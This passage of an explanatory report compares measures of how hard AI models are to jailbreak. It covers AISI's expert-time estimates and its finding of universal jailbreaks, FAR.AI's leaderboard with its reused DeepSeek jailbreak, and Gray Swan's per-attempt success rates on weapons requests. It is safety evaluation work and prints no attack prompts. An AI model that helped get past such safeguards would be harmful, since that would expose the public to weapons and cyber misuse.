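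GPT-5.5 also passed FAR.AI's test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for the model that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to get past Anthropic's and OpenAI's current defences. He compares the resulting jailbreaks to zero-days, flaws that attackers know about before the defender does.

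The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the effort of jailbreaking a model in expert time instead of money. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds that the newer one took about 40 times as much expert time to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

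In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies says that jailbreaking took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. He also found that more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance, which supports his view that gains in resistance come from companies' work on safeguards.

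The time experts need to break a safeguard reflects what a determined attacker faces better than FAR.AI's price does, because experts learn from each failure. But that time is harder to reproduce, since another team might be faster or luckier. FAR.AI, by contrast, can run the same 1,500 attacks on every new model.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, has results for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It measures the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons and 2.9 per cent for biological weapons, while Gemini 4 Neon's rates were 5.7 and 6.2 per cent. These figures count single successes, so they do not show whether either model has a universal jailbreak. Safeguards still varied widely in a public contest that month, where the rate ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 per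 cent across 24 models.

### Penetration tests and patch compliance

Network defenders use two similar measures, penetration tests and patch compliance (the share of an organisation's machines that have the required patches).

AISI's work resembles a penetration test, because the result depends on the testers' skill, time and access, and finding nothing does not prove that a system is secure. FAR.AI's leaderboard is more like a check for patch compliance, because failing it means that a developer has not applied a known fix. In an especially clear case, FAR.AI found in May 2026 that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (*Security Stress Test*, 2026).

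But full patch compliance means every listed flaw is fixed on every machine. A perfect score on FAR.AI's test means much less, even for the techniques it covers. If up to 3 in 1,000 combinations could still work, as many as 300,000 of the 100 million might.

One company's poor patching also mostly endangers that company and its customers, whereas a person whom Fable 5 refuses can ask Grok instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that security depends greatly on the least protected advanced models people can reach. This is true for any harmful task those models can do, but if only the most capable model can do the task, such as finding a flaw that every other model misses, the attacker still has to break that model's safeguards.
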